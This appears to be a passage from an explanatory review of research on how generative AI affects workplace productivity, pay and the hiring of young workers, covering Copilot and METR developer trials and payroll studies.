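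Dillon and colleagues favour the coordination explanation. The types of meeting people attended barely changed, which suggests they were not dropping some meetings and adding others. Licence holders did join late or leave early slightly more often, which a person can decide to do alone. They also finished documents with several authors about 42 hours sooner, from an average of 12 days. This can still fit the explanation, because people can catch up on colleagues' edits by themselves.

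*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier Microsoft report on the trial, found that meeting time rose significantly at some firms and fell significantly at an equal number. Some workplaces may respond to better notes by holding more meetings and others by holding fewer, but with 66 firms, a few significant results in each direction would be expected by chance. Workers with more licensed colleagues didn't change their meetings more than workers with fewer. But even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so this comparison is a weak test of what happens when a whole team gets it.

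How often people use Copilot seems to depend heavily on their employer. The share of weeks in which licence holders used it averaged 6% at one firm and 75% at another, and the firm a person worked for predicted use far better than the person's earlier work habits or industry. At firms where few people used Copilot, those who did tended to use it for email, while at firms where use was common, more of that use was in meetings.

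### An assistant for whole teams

*The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that comes closer to changing a whole team. The trial included 42 teams and 316 employees at a European technology services firm. Some teams worked as usual, and others got an AI assistant with access to the firm's own knowledge. They could ask it about a customer's history or a product's specifications, for example, which an ordinary chatbot couldn't know.

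After three months, people with the assistant worked and exchanged knowledge with more colleagues. HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, a secondary account, reports an average increase of 7.8 working contacts, compared with 1.1 in the control group. Technical support staff, the firm's specialists, became more sought after as sources of knowledge. Sales staff increased their output most, by about 3.6 projects each over the three months.

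The increase in contacts may seem surprising, since the tool can answer questions in a colleague's place. In the original abstract, the researchers suggest that the assistant makes collaboration easier by translating between people with different expertise. In the revised one, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, they suggest that it frees up time that people then spend with colleagues. Both explanations are plausible, and the count of contacts doesn't show which is right. HCL Review also mentions training and strong support from the firm's leaders, which could have brought people together on their own. More contacts may not be good for a specialist who now answers more questions. The extra projects are better evidence of a benefit, though their number doesn't show how large or profitable they were.

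By contrast, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Beyond Productivity* describes software developers who collaborated less once they had AI and spent more of their time coding, partly because less experienced developers no longer had to ask senior colleagues for help. Perhaps the difference is that a developer can often finish a piece of code alone, while a salesperson at a technology firm needs the support department to deliver what the customer has bought.

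### From a faster task to a faster week

A large saving on one task becomes a small one over the whole job, and the arithmetic is simple. Let a job take one unit of time, and let AI make a share s of it k times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − s, and the faster part takes s/k, so

total speed = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k).

If AI doubles the speed of 30% of the work, s is 0.3 and k is 2. The job then takes 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the old time, so overall speed rises by about 18%. Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. The overall speedup is A in the translation agency's hiring formula if people spend all the time they save on the same kind of work.

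| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 1.25 times as fast | Twice as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| 30% | 6% | 18% | 43% |
| 60% | 14% | 43% | 150% |

An AI that did 30% of a job instantly would raise total speed by at most 43%, the same gain as doubling the speed of 60% of the job. This is one reason to expect more from AI agents than from assistants. Better answers in a chat window mostly speed up the tasks AI already helps with, but software that can open files, run the analysis and send the result also increases the share of the job that AI speeds up.

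The same arithmetic gives similar total gains for the writing trial and the Copilot trial. Noy and Zhang's writers took 40% less time, so they worked about 1.7 times as fast (k ≈ 1.7). If a marketing manager spends a tenth of the week on such texts, total speed rises by only about 4%. Copilot users saved 17% of their email time, and email took up 29% of a 40-hour week, so their total speed rose by about 5%.

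Checking what the AI wrote can shrink the gain further. If checking takes 5% of the old working time, the job in the first example takes 0.90 of that time instead of 0.85, and the gain drops from 18% to 11%. Workers may also keep some of the saved time for themselves. If they put only half of what remains into more work, output rises by less than 6%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show how people could draft reports twice as fast with hardly any difference in the firm's quarterly figures.

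Waiting time is a separate problem, since the formula includes only hours of work, while customers care how many days they wait. If a manager won't get to a report until Thursday, the customer won't receive it any sooner because the analyst finished it on Monday instead of Tuesday.

### Sales at an online retailer

A firm can also earn more from AI without saving any staff time. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of shoppers and products at a large cross-border online retailer. Over six months in 2023 and 2024, the retailer added generative AI to seven of its customer-facing operations, one experiment at a time, and compared sales with and without it. Inputs and prices stayed the same, so any extra sales counted as a gain in productivity.

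Columbia Business School's *GenAI Adds ~$5 per Customer in Annual Sales* (2025) found that the effects of generative AI ranged from nothing detectable to 16.3% more sales. A chatbot had the largest effect, raising the share of shoppers who bought something by 11 to 16%. AI in the search function added about 3%. Personalised content did little, and AI in Google advertising backfired without careful adjustment. Together the improvements added about $5 per customer in annual sales.

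Fang and colleagues attribute the wide range to what the retailer was doing before. A chatbot can win many sales by answering questions that previously went unanswered, but replacing a well-tuned recommendation system with a language model leaves little room for improvement. In office work, too, an AI assistant will probably help most where people now do a job badly or not at all, and in those cases it may not take work away from anyone.

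*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* provides strong evidence that generative AI can raise a firm's sales, because the retailer assigned it at random and measured purchases instead of opinions. It is much weaker evidence about national output, since some of the added sales may have come from competitors. It also doesn't measure output per office worker.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Pay should eventually rise if AI makes workers much more valuable, and paid hours should fall if it lets employers use less labour. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for both effects in Denmark, where the national statistics office can link survey answers to tax records of each person's monthly pay and hours. Their main survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including accountants, office clerks, software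 developers, journalists, teachers and HR professionals.

By then chatbots were common at work, especially where employers promoted them. In workplaces that did nothing to promote them, about 40% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and trained the staff, 93% had used one for work, 28% used one daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. These employers may also have keener staff, so their policies may not explain the whole difference.

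Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work. This may not contradict the Copilot trial, in which the mix of tasks didn't change, because "other tasks" could easily mean phone calls or conversations, which Microsoft's logs don't record. About 8% of users had taken on new work that existed only because of chatbots, and where the employer promoted chatbots, about 17% had. They drafted new kinds of content, or used some of the saved time to review AI output for quality and legal compliance or to write rules for how colleagues should use the tools.

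Chatbot use had no detectable effect on pay or hours by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare workers who used chatbots with workers who didn't, before and after the launch. Their estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages all centre on zero and exclude average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users, among people who reported large productivity gains, or in any of the 11 occupations studied. Total wage bills didn't change at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

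The Danish estimates don't exclude a pay effect of less than 2%. US workers reported time savings equal to 2.2% of all hours, or about 5% for the average user, since under half of them use AI. If employers passed a third of that 5% on in wages, users' pay would rise by about 1.6%, within that range. The Danish estimates do exclude the much larger changes one might expect from the 20 to 60% gains in task experiments.

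Pay might not follow productivity even if the gains are real. An employer who bought the tool and paid for the training may keep the proceeds. Workers may take the benefit as a less tiresome job, as Copilot users partly did when they worked less in the evening. Slow wage-setting is a less convincing explanation, because most of the Danish workers negotiate their pay every year.

The null result for hours needs more caution because employers report the hours, and a salaried employee who answers fewer emails at night may still have the same hours on record. The method also compares users with non-users in the same labour market. If AI lowered pay equally for all accountants, whether or not they used it, the estimate would still be zero.

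Users did move into new occupations more often than non-users, especially into IT support and office administration. These jobs don't require a particular degree, and a chatbot might help a newcomer cope with unfamiliar work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other employed workers. AI may not be the reason, since people usually change occupation when someone offers them more money, and people who try a new tool early may also be more likely to look for a better job. Too few users switched to affect average earnings.

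The Danish results are also older than the paper's 2026 date suggests. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) had already reported small effects from the same two surveys. The 2026 version gives more space to the reorganisation of work but adds no later survey, and the records stop in December 2024. AI agents accounted for very little use at that point, so the study is good evidence on two years of chatbot use but provides none on software that carries out whole tasks.

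### National productivity

Firms' own reports resemble the Danish results. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues, who found that many firms had adopted generative AI but few saw much effect on employment or on productivity measured by revenue. Managers may not notice a gain of 2 or 3%, especially in a year when sales rise or fall by 10% for other reasons.

The effect of AI is also hard to detect in national statistics. US workers' reported time savings grew by 0.6% of all hours worked in the year to early 2026. If they had turned all of that extra time into output, productivity growth would have been about 0.6 percentage points higher. That would be a large contribution for a single technology, but US productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next because of recessions, recoveries and shifts between industries. Productivity growth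 in a single year is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is raising productivity.

Humlum and Vestergaard cite a much lower forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicted in 2025 that AI would add under 0.07 percentage points a year over a decade to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). The figure from reported time savings is nearly nine times as high. The two aren't strictly comparable, and the truth could well lie between them, since people may overestimate the time they save and don't turn all of it into output. But Acemoglu's forecast looks low now that agents can take over work that chatbots only assisted with.

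Robert Solow described a similar gap in 1987, when he remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later proposed an explanation called the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a technology with many uses, it first spends staff time on training, new procedures and failed attempts. Statisticians count those hours as labour but don't count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity stalls or falls. Later the firm uses the know-how to produce more, and measured productivity rises faster than before.

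Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark may be at the bottom of such a J-curve. The training, new checking tasks and flat earnings are consistent with this, but also with a technology that saves little time. Only the J-curve explanation predicts that the workplaces that invested most in training and reorganisation will eventually pull ahead in revenue per worker. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test this because their revenue data ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

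## Software developers: why measured and felt gains differ

Studies of office work often measure time or pay because few employers record how much an accountant or a manager produces. Software development is easier to observe because developers keep their code in shared systems that log every change, so researchers can count what they finish as well as the hours they spend. Some studies have also asked developers how much faster they thought AI made them, and the answers can differ widely from the measured result.

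### Three companies, 26% more completed tasks

Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer each gave a random subset of their developers GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a person types. The companies designed and ran the trials, according to the business school MIT Sloan, and economists analysed the data. Cui, Demirer and colleagues pooled the results for 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* and found that those who used the tool completed 26.08% more tasks. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it, but this doesn't show whether companies will hire more young developers or fewer.

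The estimate has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, a measure of how far it would typically miss the true effect by chance. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 6% to 46%. An effect of zero is therefore unlikely, but for a team of 20 developers, the true gain could be anywhere from about one extra person's work to about nine. Each trial's own estimate was imprecise, and Cui and colleagues report that results varied between trials, so the average may not describe any of the three companies well.

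The trials also measured completed tasks by counting pull requests, which can rise without more work getting done. A pull request is a package of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and add to the shared code. A developer who splits one change into three pull requests is counted as completing three tasks instead of one. Counting lines of code has a similar flaw, since AI may write longer code that does the same thing.

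Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used difference-in-differences on records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted later or not at all. After a firm adopted AI agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of issues they resolved, such as bugs in the working product, barely rose, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues didn't appear to have become larger either, based on sizes Chen and Stratton predicted from issue descriptions and other data. The extra code was held up in review, where checks took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more changes needed revision.

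This study is weaker evidence than a trial because it lacked random assignment, but it follows the work through more stages, and its results are consistent with AI speeding up only one part of the job. For assistants that suggest code, it found only 5% more pull requests, an increase that could be due to chance. This estimate may be so far below 26% partly because it covers everyone at an adopting firm, including people who never used the tool.

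### The trial that found a slowdown

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, avoided the counting problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Its trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour.

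1. Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and split anything that would take more than about two hours.
2. Before starting, the developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was available, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
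4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it to the project's normal review.
5. The developer reported how long the task had taken, including any corrections after review.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

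The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take long. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. A developer never sees how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse.

### What could explain the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. Developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were also large and old, with more than a million lines of code on average, and developers said that AI performed badly on them. The work relied heavily on tacit knowledge, such as how a project's parts fit together and what its reviewers expect, which the AI didn't use. The AI was also unreliable.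 Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Finally, developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it where it slowed them down.

The evidence on the other 16 explanations was either unclear or negative. These are the ones that bear most on how far to trust the result:

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Verdict |
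|---|---|---|
| Too little practice with AI tools | Only 44% had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over 30 to 50 hours | Unclear |
| Heavy AI users avoided the trial | They may have been less willing to work without AI | Unclear |
| Developers overused AI because they were in a study | Some said they did, but those who used it normally slowed down about as much | Unclear |
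| AI led developers to do more than the task required | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, but those who noticed such growth slowed down less | Unclear |
| Developers accepted slower work because it was easier | Some found AI less tiring, and many kept using Cursor | Unclear |
| Waiting for the AI | It took 4% of their time | Unclear |
| An unfamiliar code editor | Those who used a similar editor with and without AI still took 24% longer | Unlikely |
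| Developers broke the rules | Three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings | Unlikely |
| Outdated models | Most used leading models of the time | Unlikely |

With only 16 developers, any comparison of subgroups is shaky, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single piece of this evidence. The objection that developers lacked practice with the AI tools is the hardest to dismiss. In a reply quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, one of METR's researchers accepts that some skills may come only after hundreds of hours of use. The researcher adds that long experience with AI might make people worse at working without it. AI would then look better in a trial even if people worked no faster with it than before.

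Slower work may have felt faster because it involved less concentrated effort, which may make time seem shorter. In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible.

Developers sometimes underestimate their gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which freelance developers wrote a small, self-contained program 56% faster with GitHub Copilot but estimated the gain at about 35%. The program was a basic web server, a common exercise, so the model had probably seen many examples in training. The error can evidently go in either direction, depending on the work, so applying a standard discount to self-reported gains would not correct it.

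### A follow-up that lost its most useful tasks

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It included some smaller and younger projects, and paid developers $50 an hour, less than in the first trial. In February 2026 Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were an unreliable measure of AI's current effect on developers' productivity.

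| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates rules out zero effect. The bigger problem was which developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another didn't complete any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The recorded hours also became harder to interpret, since some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

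A small example shows how withheld tasks distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would cut the time by 60% on four of them and by 10% on the other six. The true average saving is

(4 × 60% + 6 × 10%) ÷ 10 = 30%.

If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI helps most, the trial includes only the other six, and the measured saving is 10%. If the developer withholds two of the four, the measured saving is 22.5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks included in the trial. A developer who refuses to take part removes all ten tasks, and the estimate falls further if AI helps such people more than average.

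The bias depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. A blogger's reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), suggests that they know a little. It estimates that AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and by 5% on the rest, for an average of 6%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones AI helped most, which raised the average to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speedup, so the 20% figure illustrates how much the missing data could matter and is not a corrected result.

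METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. That seems right, because the selection problems mostly lower the estimated speedup, and the result for returning developers had moved a long way from a 19% slowdown despite them.

### Measuring a speedup when nobody will work without AI

Nine months later METR tried a design that gave nobody a reason to refuse. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had AI and worked on the same task, making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the other group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

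Since the comparison group also had AI, the gain over working unaided should be even larger, if Opus 4.6 helped at all. But the task was new, gave no one a particular advantage, and had a clear score, whereas maintaining a ten-year-old project involves unwritten conventions and demanding reviewers. One pilot task can't show how large the gain is on that kind of project, but it does make the slowdown of early 2025 a poor guide to current tools.

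Records from AI companies also suggest large gains, but they raise the same question of what to count. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues reject its assumptions. Much of the extra code at the 718 firms didn't turn into extra finished work, which is a reason for caution here.

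METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at results instead, estimating how fast Anthropic's models improve. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, puts the estimate at about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that attribution.

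### What workers' and managers' estimates are worth

Surveys avoid the refusal problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one, but they still rely on developers' guesses. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding tools, finds that results were most consistently positive when studies asked developers for their impressions. Objective measurements and statistical tests produced more neutral and negative results.

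Part of the gap between measured and felt gains comes from which question is asked. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of a developer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on code changes, with each document or change taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change.

- The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- If the developer keeps spending four hours on each activity, the new day's work is four documents and eight code changes. Without AI it would have taken 12 hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%.

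If the developer chooses tasks sensibly, the true increase in value lies between the two figures, because the extra code changes weren't worth the hour each would have taken without AI. In a job where each code change had taken five hours and AI made them five times as fast, the two figures could be 67% and 200%. Asking workers how long today's work would have taken without AI gives the higher figure.

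In *Exploratory Transcript Analysis for Estimating Time Savings from Coding Agents*, METR (2026) used a language model to analyze 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with the agent Claude Code. The model estimated that their tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR treats this as a rough upper limit on their productivity gain. The estimate leaves out meetings and other work done without the agent, and in one small sample, nearly half of the estimated time was for work that the person wouldn't otherwise have done.

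The same difference appears when workers estimate their own gains. METR (2026), in *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, surveyed 349 developers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's first trial, which had different participants, was measuring a slowdown that month.

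Even the lower answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and judged both claims exaggerated.

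These results cast some doubt on the 2.2% of working hours that US workers say they save. But most of those workers aren't maintaining million-line programs, so METR's slowdown doesn't show that their figure is too high. Surveys are more informative when researchers ask about value as well as speed, and ask the same people the same questions over time. The answers can then show a trend even if everyone exaggerates, as long as they don't start to exaggerate more.

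METR also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may give more grounded answers than the workers. This is worth trying, but people outside the work can also misjudge it. In the first trial, the economists and machine learning specialists overestimated AI's help by more than the developers did. Managers who chose the tool also have a reason to believe in it. Managers are probably more reliable on facts they can look up, such as how many features reached customers and how long finished code waited for review.

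## Young workers in occupations exposed to AI: the payroll and survey evidence

Firms can shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled, so if AI is reducing the demand for office work, people looking for their first job should be the first to notice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this effect in records from ADP, a payroll company whose US client firms together employ more than 26 million workers. The August 2026 revision of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracks employment through June 2026.

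### A 19% gap among workers aged 22 to 25

The main sample contains firms that ADP served in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The economists ranked occupations by the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people whom each set of occupations employed at the start, the exposed ones now had 89 and the others 110:

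89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, with data up to July 2025, the same calculation gave 15%.

Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 1.9%, so the 19% figure is not the share of young people's jobs that disappeared. The exposed occupations employed 57% of the age group at the start, so an 11% fall there removed about 6% of the group's jobs, and growth in other occupations replaced most of them. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% at ages 35 to 40.

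The gap also appears only among young workers. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10%, much as it did in less exposed occupations. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so the records show no general loss of jobs to AI.

### Fewer hires, but little change in pay

The employment gap between young workers in highly exposed occupations and those in the least exposed fifth came from hiring. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed at all ages. Among young workers, hiring fell further in highly exposed occupations, while departures fell at least as much there as in the least exposed fifth. A wave of lay-offs would have made departures fall less in the exposed occupations.

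*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds the same pattern in unemployment, which has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially for the young. Unemployment has risen more there because people take longer to find a new job, and the rate at which they lose or leave jobs explains none of the difference. Lay-offs may still play some part in places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims by Hyman and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more lay-offs among graduates in exposed work.

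Base pay barely changed with exposure to AI, though one might expect employers who wanted fewer young workers to offer them less. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link with exposure. Employers are often reluctant to cut pay, even for new recruits, so they may adjust the number of workers first. The payroll records also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a larger part of earnings in well-paid exposed jobs, so some changes in pay could be missing from the data.

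### Why AI might replace juniors first

The payroll study proposes that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach. A newly qualified accountant knows the tax rules and the standard layout of a balance sheet, and a language model has learned both from text. A colleague with 20 years of practice also has tacit knowledge, such as knowing which clients tend to forget part of their income and how to raise the subject with them. If AI can do the routine work, the firm may get more out of the experienced accountant and have less use for the new one.

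To test this, the economists scored occupations on both kinds of knowledge. The codified score draws mainly on the formal education a job requires, along with subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score draws on required experience and on-the-job training, along with activities such as resolving conflicts and coaching. Young workers' employment grew more slowly where the codified score was high, and the employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster where the tacit score was high. Among occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the tacit result holds, but the codified result is no longer statistically significant. Because the codified score largely measures education, this test can hardly separate codified knowledge from education.

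A second test uses Anthropic's published data on conversations with its model Claude, which show the occupational tasks people use it for and whether they mostly hand over the task (automating use) or work on it with Claude's help (complementary use). In occupations where the share of automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and under 2 points in every older group. Complementary use had no clear link with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

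This is the best evidence in the study that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would particularly affect occupations whose tasks people delegate to a chatbot. It isn't proof, since tasks that are easy to hand to Claude may also be easy to outsource or to automate with ordinary software. The figures also cover only the users of one company's model, and Yin and Ogut's experiment showed that using a different platform's logs can nearly double such an estimate. The newer releases of the Claude data give a similar result for automating use (8.4 points at ages 22 to 25) but a less clear one for complementary use.

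Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the labour force. This is weak additional evidence that AI reduced their employment, because those states may also have more of the technology firms that over-hired during the pandemic.

### The awkward case of customer support

According to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, young customer-service representatives and software developers are the best-known examples of the decline. But customer service doesn't fit the theory about codified knowledge very well. The support tool that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied passed on the best workers' tacit knowledge to newcomers, which might have been a reason to hire more of them.

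Employers might hire fewer novices for three reasons. First, customers don't contact a helpline more often when it becomes cheaper to run, so the elasticity of demand for support is probably well below 1, and faster work then means fewer hours. Second, newer systems can answer customers directly, an automating use that leaves novices with nothing to learn. Third, AI may make it easier to move the work abroad. Most of the workers in the customer-support study were in the Philippines, and US payroll records would show such a move only as lost jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that outsourcing explains the whole pattern, because they also find a gap in occupations that people can't do remotely.

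The timing is harder to explain as an effect of AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out in *Looking for the Ladder* that almost half of the decline among young software and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT had then been out for seven months, and OpenAI had yet to launch the version with security assurances for companies. Few employers could have rebuilt their support desks around a language model so quickly. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation, but that would have been risky given how often the early models made things up.

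### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

Iscenko and Curto Millet think that interest rates explain the decline better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and benefits from this conclusion. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and job postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. About 38% of workers in those occupations, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth, are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Postings for exposed occupations also fell more steeply in early 2020, when generative AI couldn't have been the cause.

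A general hiring slowdown could look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation employs equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, and stops hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size, because the people who age into them replace those who age out. Consistent with this explanation, postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since 2022.

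*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) responds to the interest-rate argument. Using other researchers' estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates, it finds that AI-exposed occupations react less than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has low AI exposure. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the paper's estimate. However, the sensitivity figures are a poor guide to this episode because they come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect industries that produce goods, and don't distinguish young workers from older ones.

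In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) examined how whole industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy and found that industries with high AI exposure aren't especially sensitive on average. These policy changes might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025, so interest rates probably contributed but don't account for most of it.

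The ageing argument is stronger than the one about sensitivity to interest rates. People in exposed occupations are more likely to start at 22 or later, because more of those jobs require a degree, so an economy-wide slowdown in hiring would shrink the youngest group in those occupations faster. The payroll study partly answers this argument by finding a similar gap at ages 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree, where people in exposed and less exposed work start at more similar ages.

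The study also emphasizes that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. One lasting cut in hiring could produce almost four years of steady decline, which weakens this point. Suppose that everyone enters an occupation at 22, and that the yearly intake drops by 20% in late 2022 and stays there. The group aged 22 to 25 then loses about 5% a year, as smaller intakes replace the larger ones, and is down the full 20% only in late 2026. If the gap keeps widening through 2027, a single cut will no longer be enough to explain it. Hiring has also stayed low even though rates have since come down, which is a separate weakness in the interest-rate explanation.

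The pandemic also makes the starting point uncertain. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the earlier rise, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level, so a return to normal after the pandemic can't explain them. But relative employment was already falling before ChatGPT's release, which complicates the case that AI caused the decline.

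Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other forces probably caused at least some of the drop before 2024. In their reply on timing, they compared exposed and less exposed staff within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as a fall in its sales. On this measure the decline becomes significant only in 2024, which is much easier to reconcile with the spread of AI at work. In the August 2026 revision, the within-firm estimates still show a decline, but they are sensitive to the choice of sample and to changes in how the economists processed the data.

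### Education as a confounder or a channel

To test rival explanations, the study compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, holding other features constant. Controlling for education makes by far the biggest difference. The table gives the gap in employment growth at ages 22 to 25, in percentage points. The longer sample covers firms with records since 2018, and the economists prefer it because it shows pre-pandemic trends.

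| What the comparison holds constant | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
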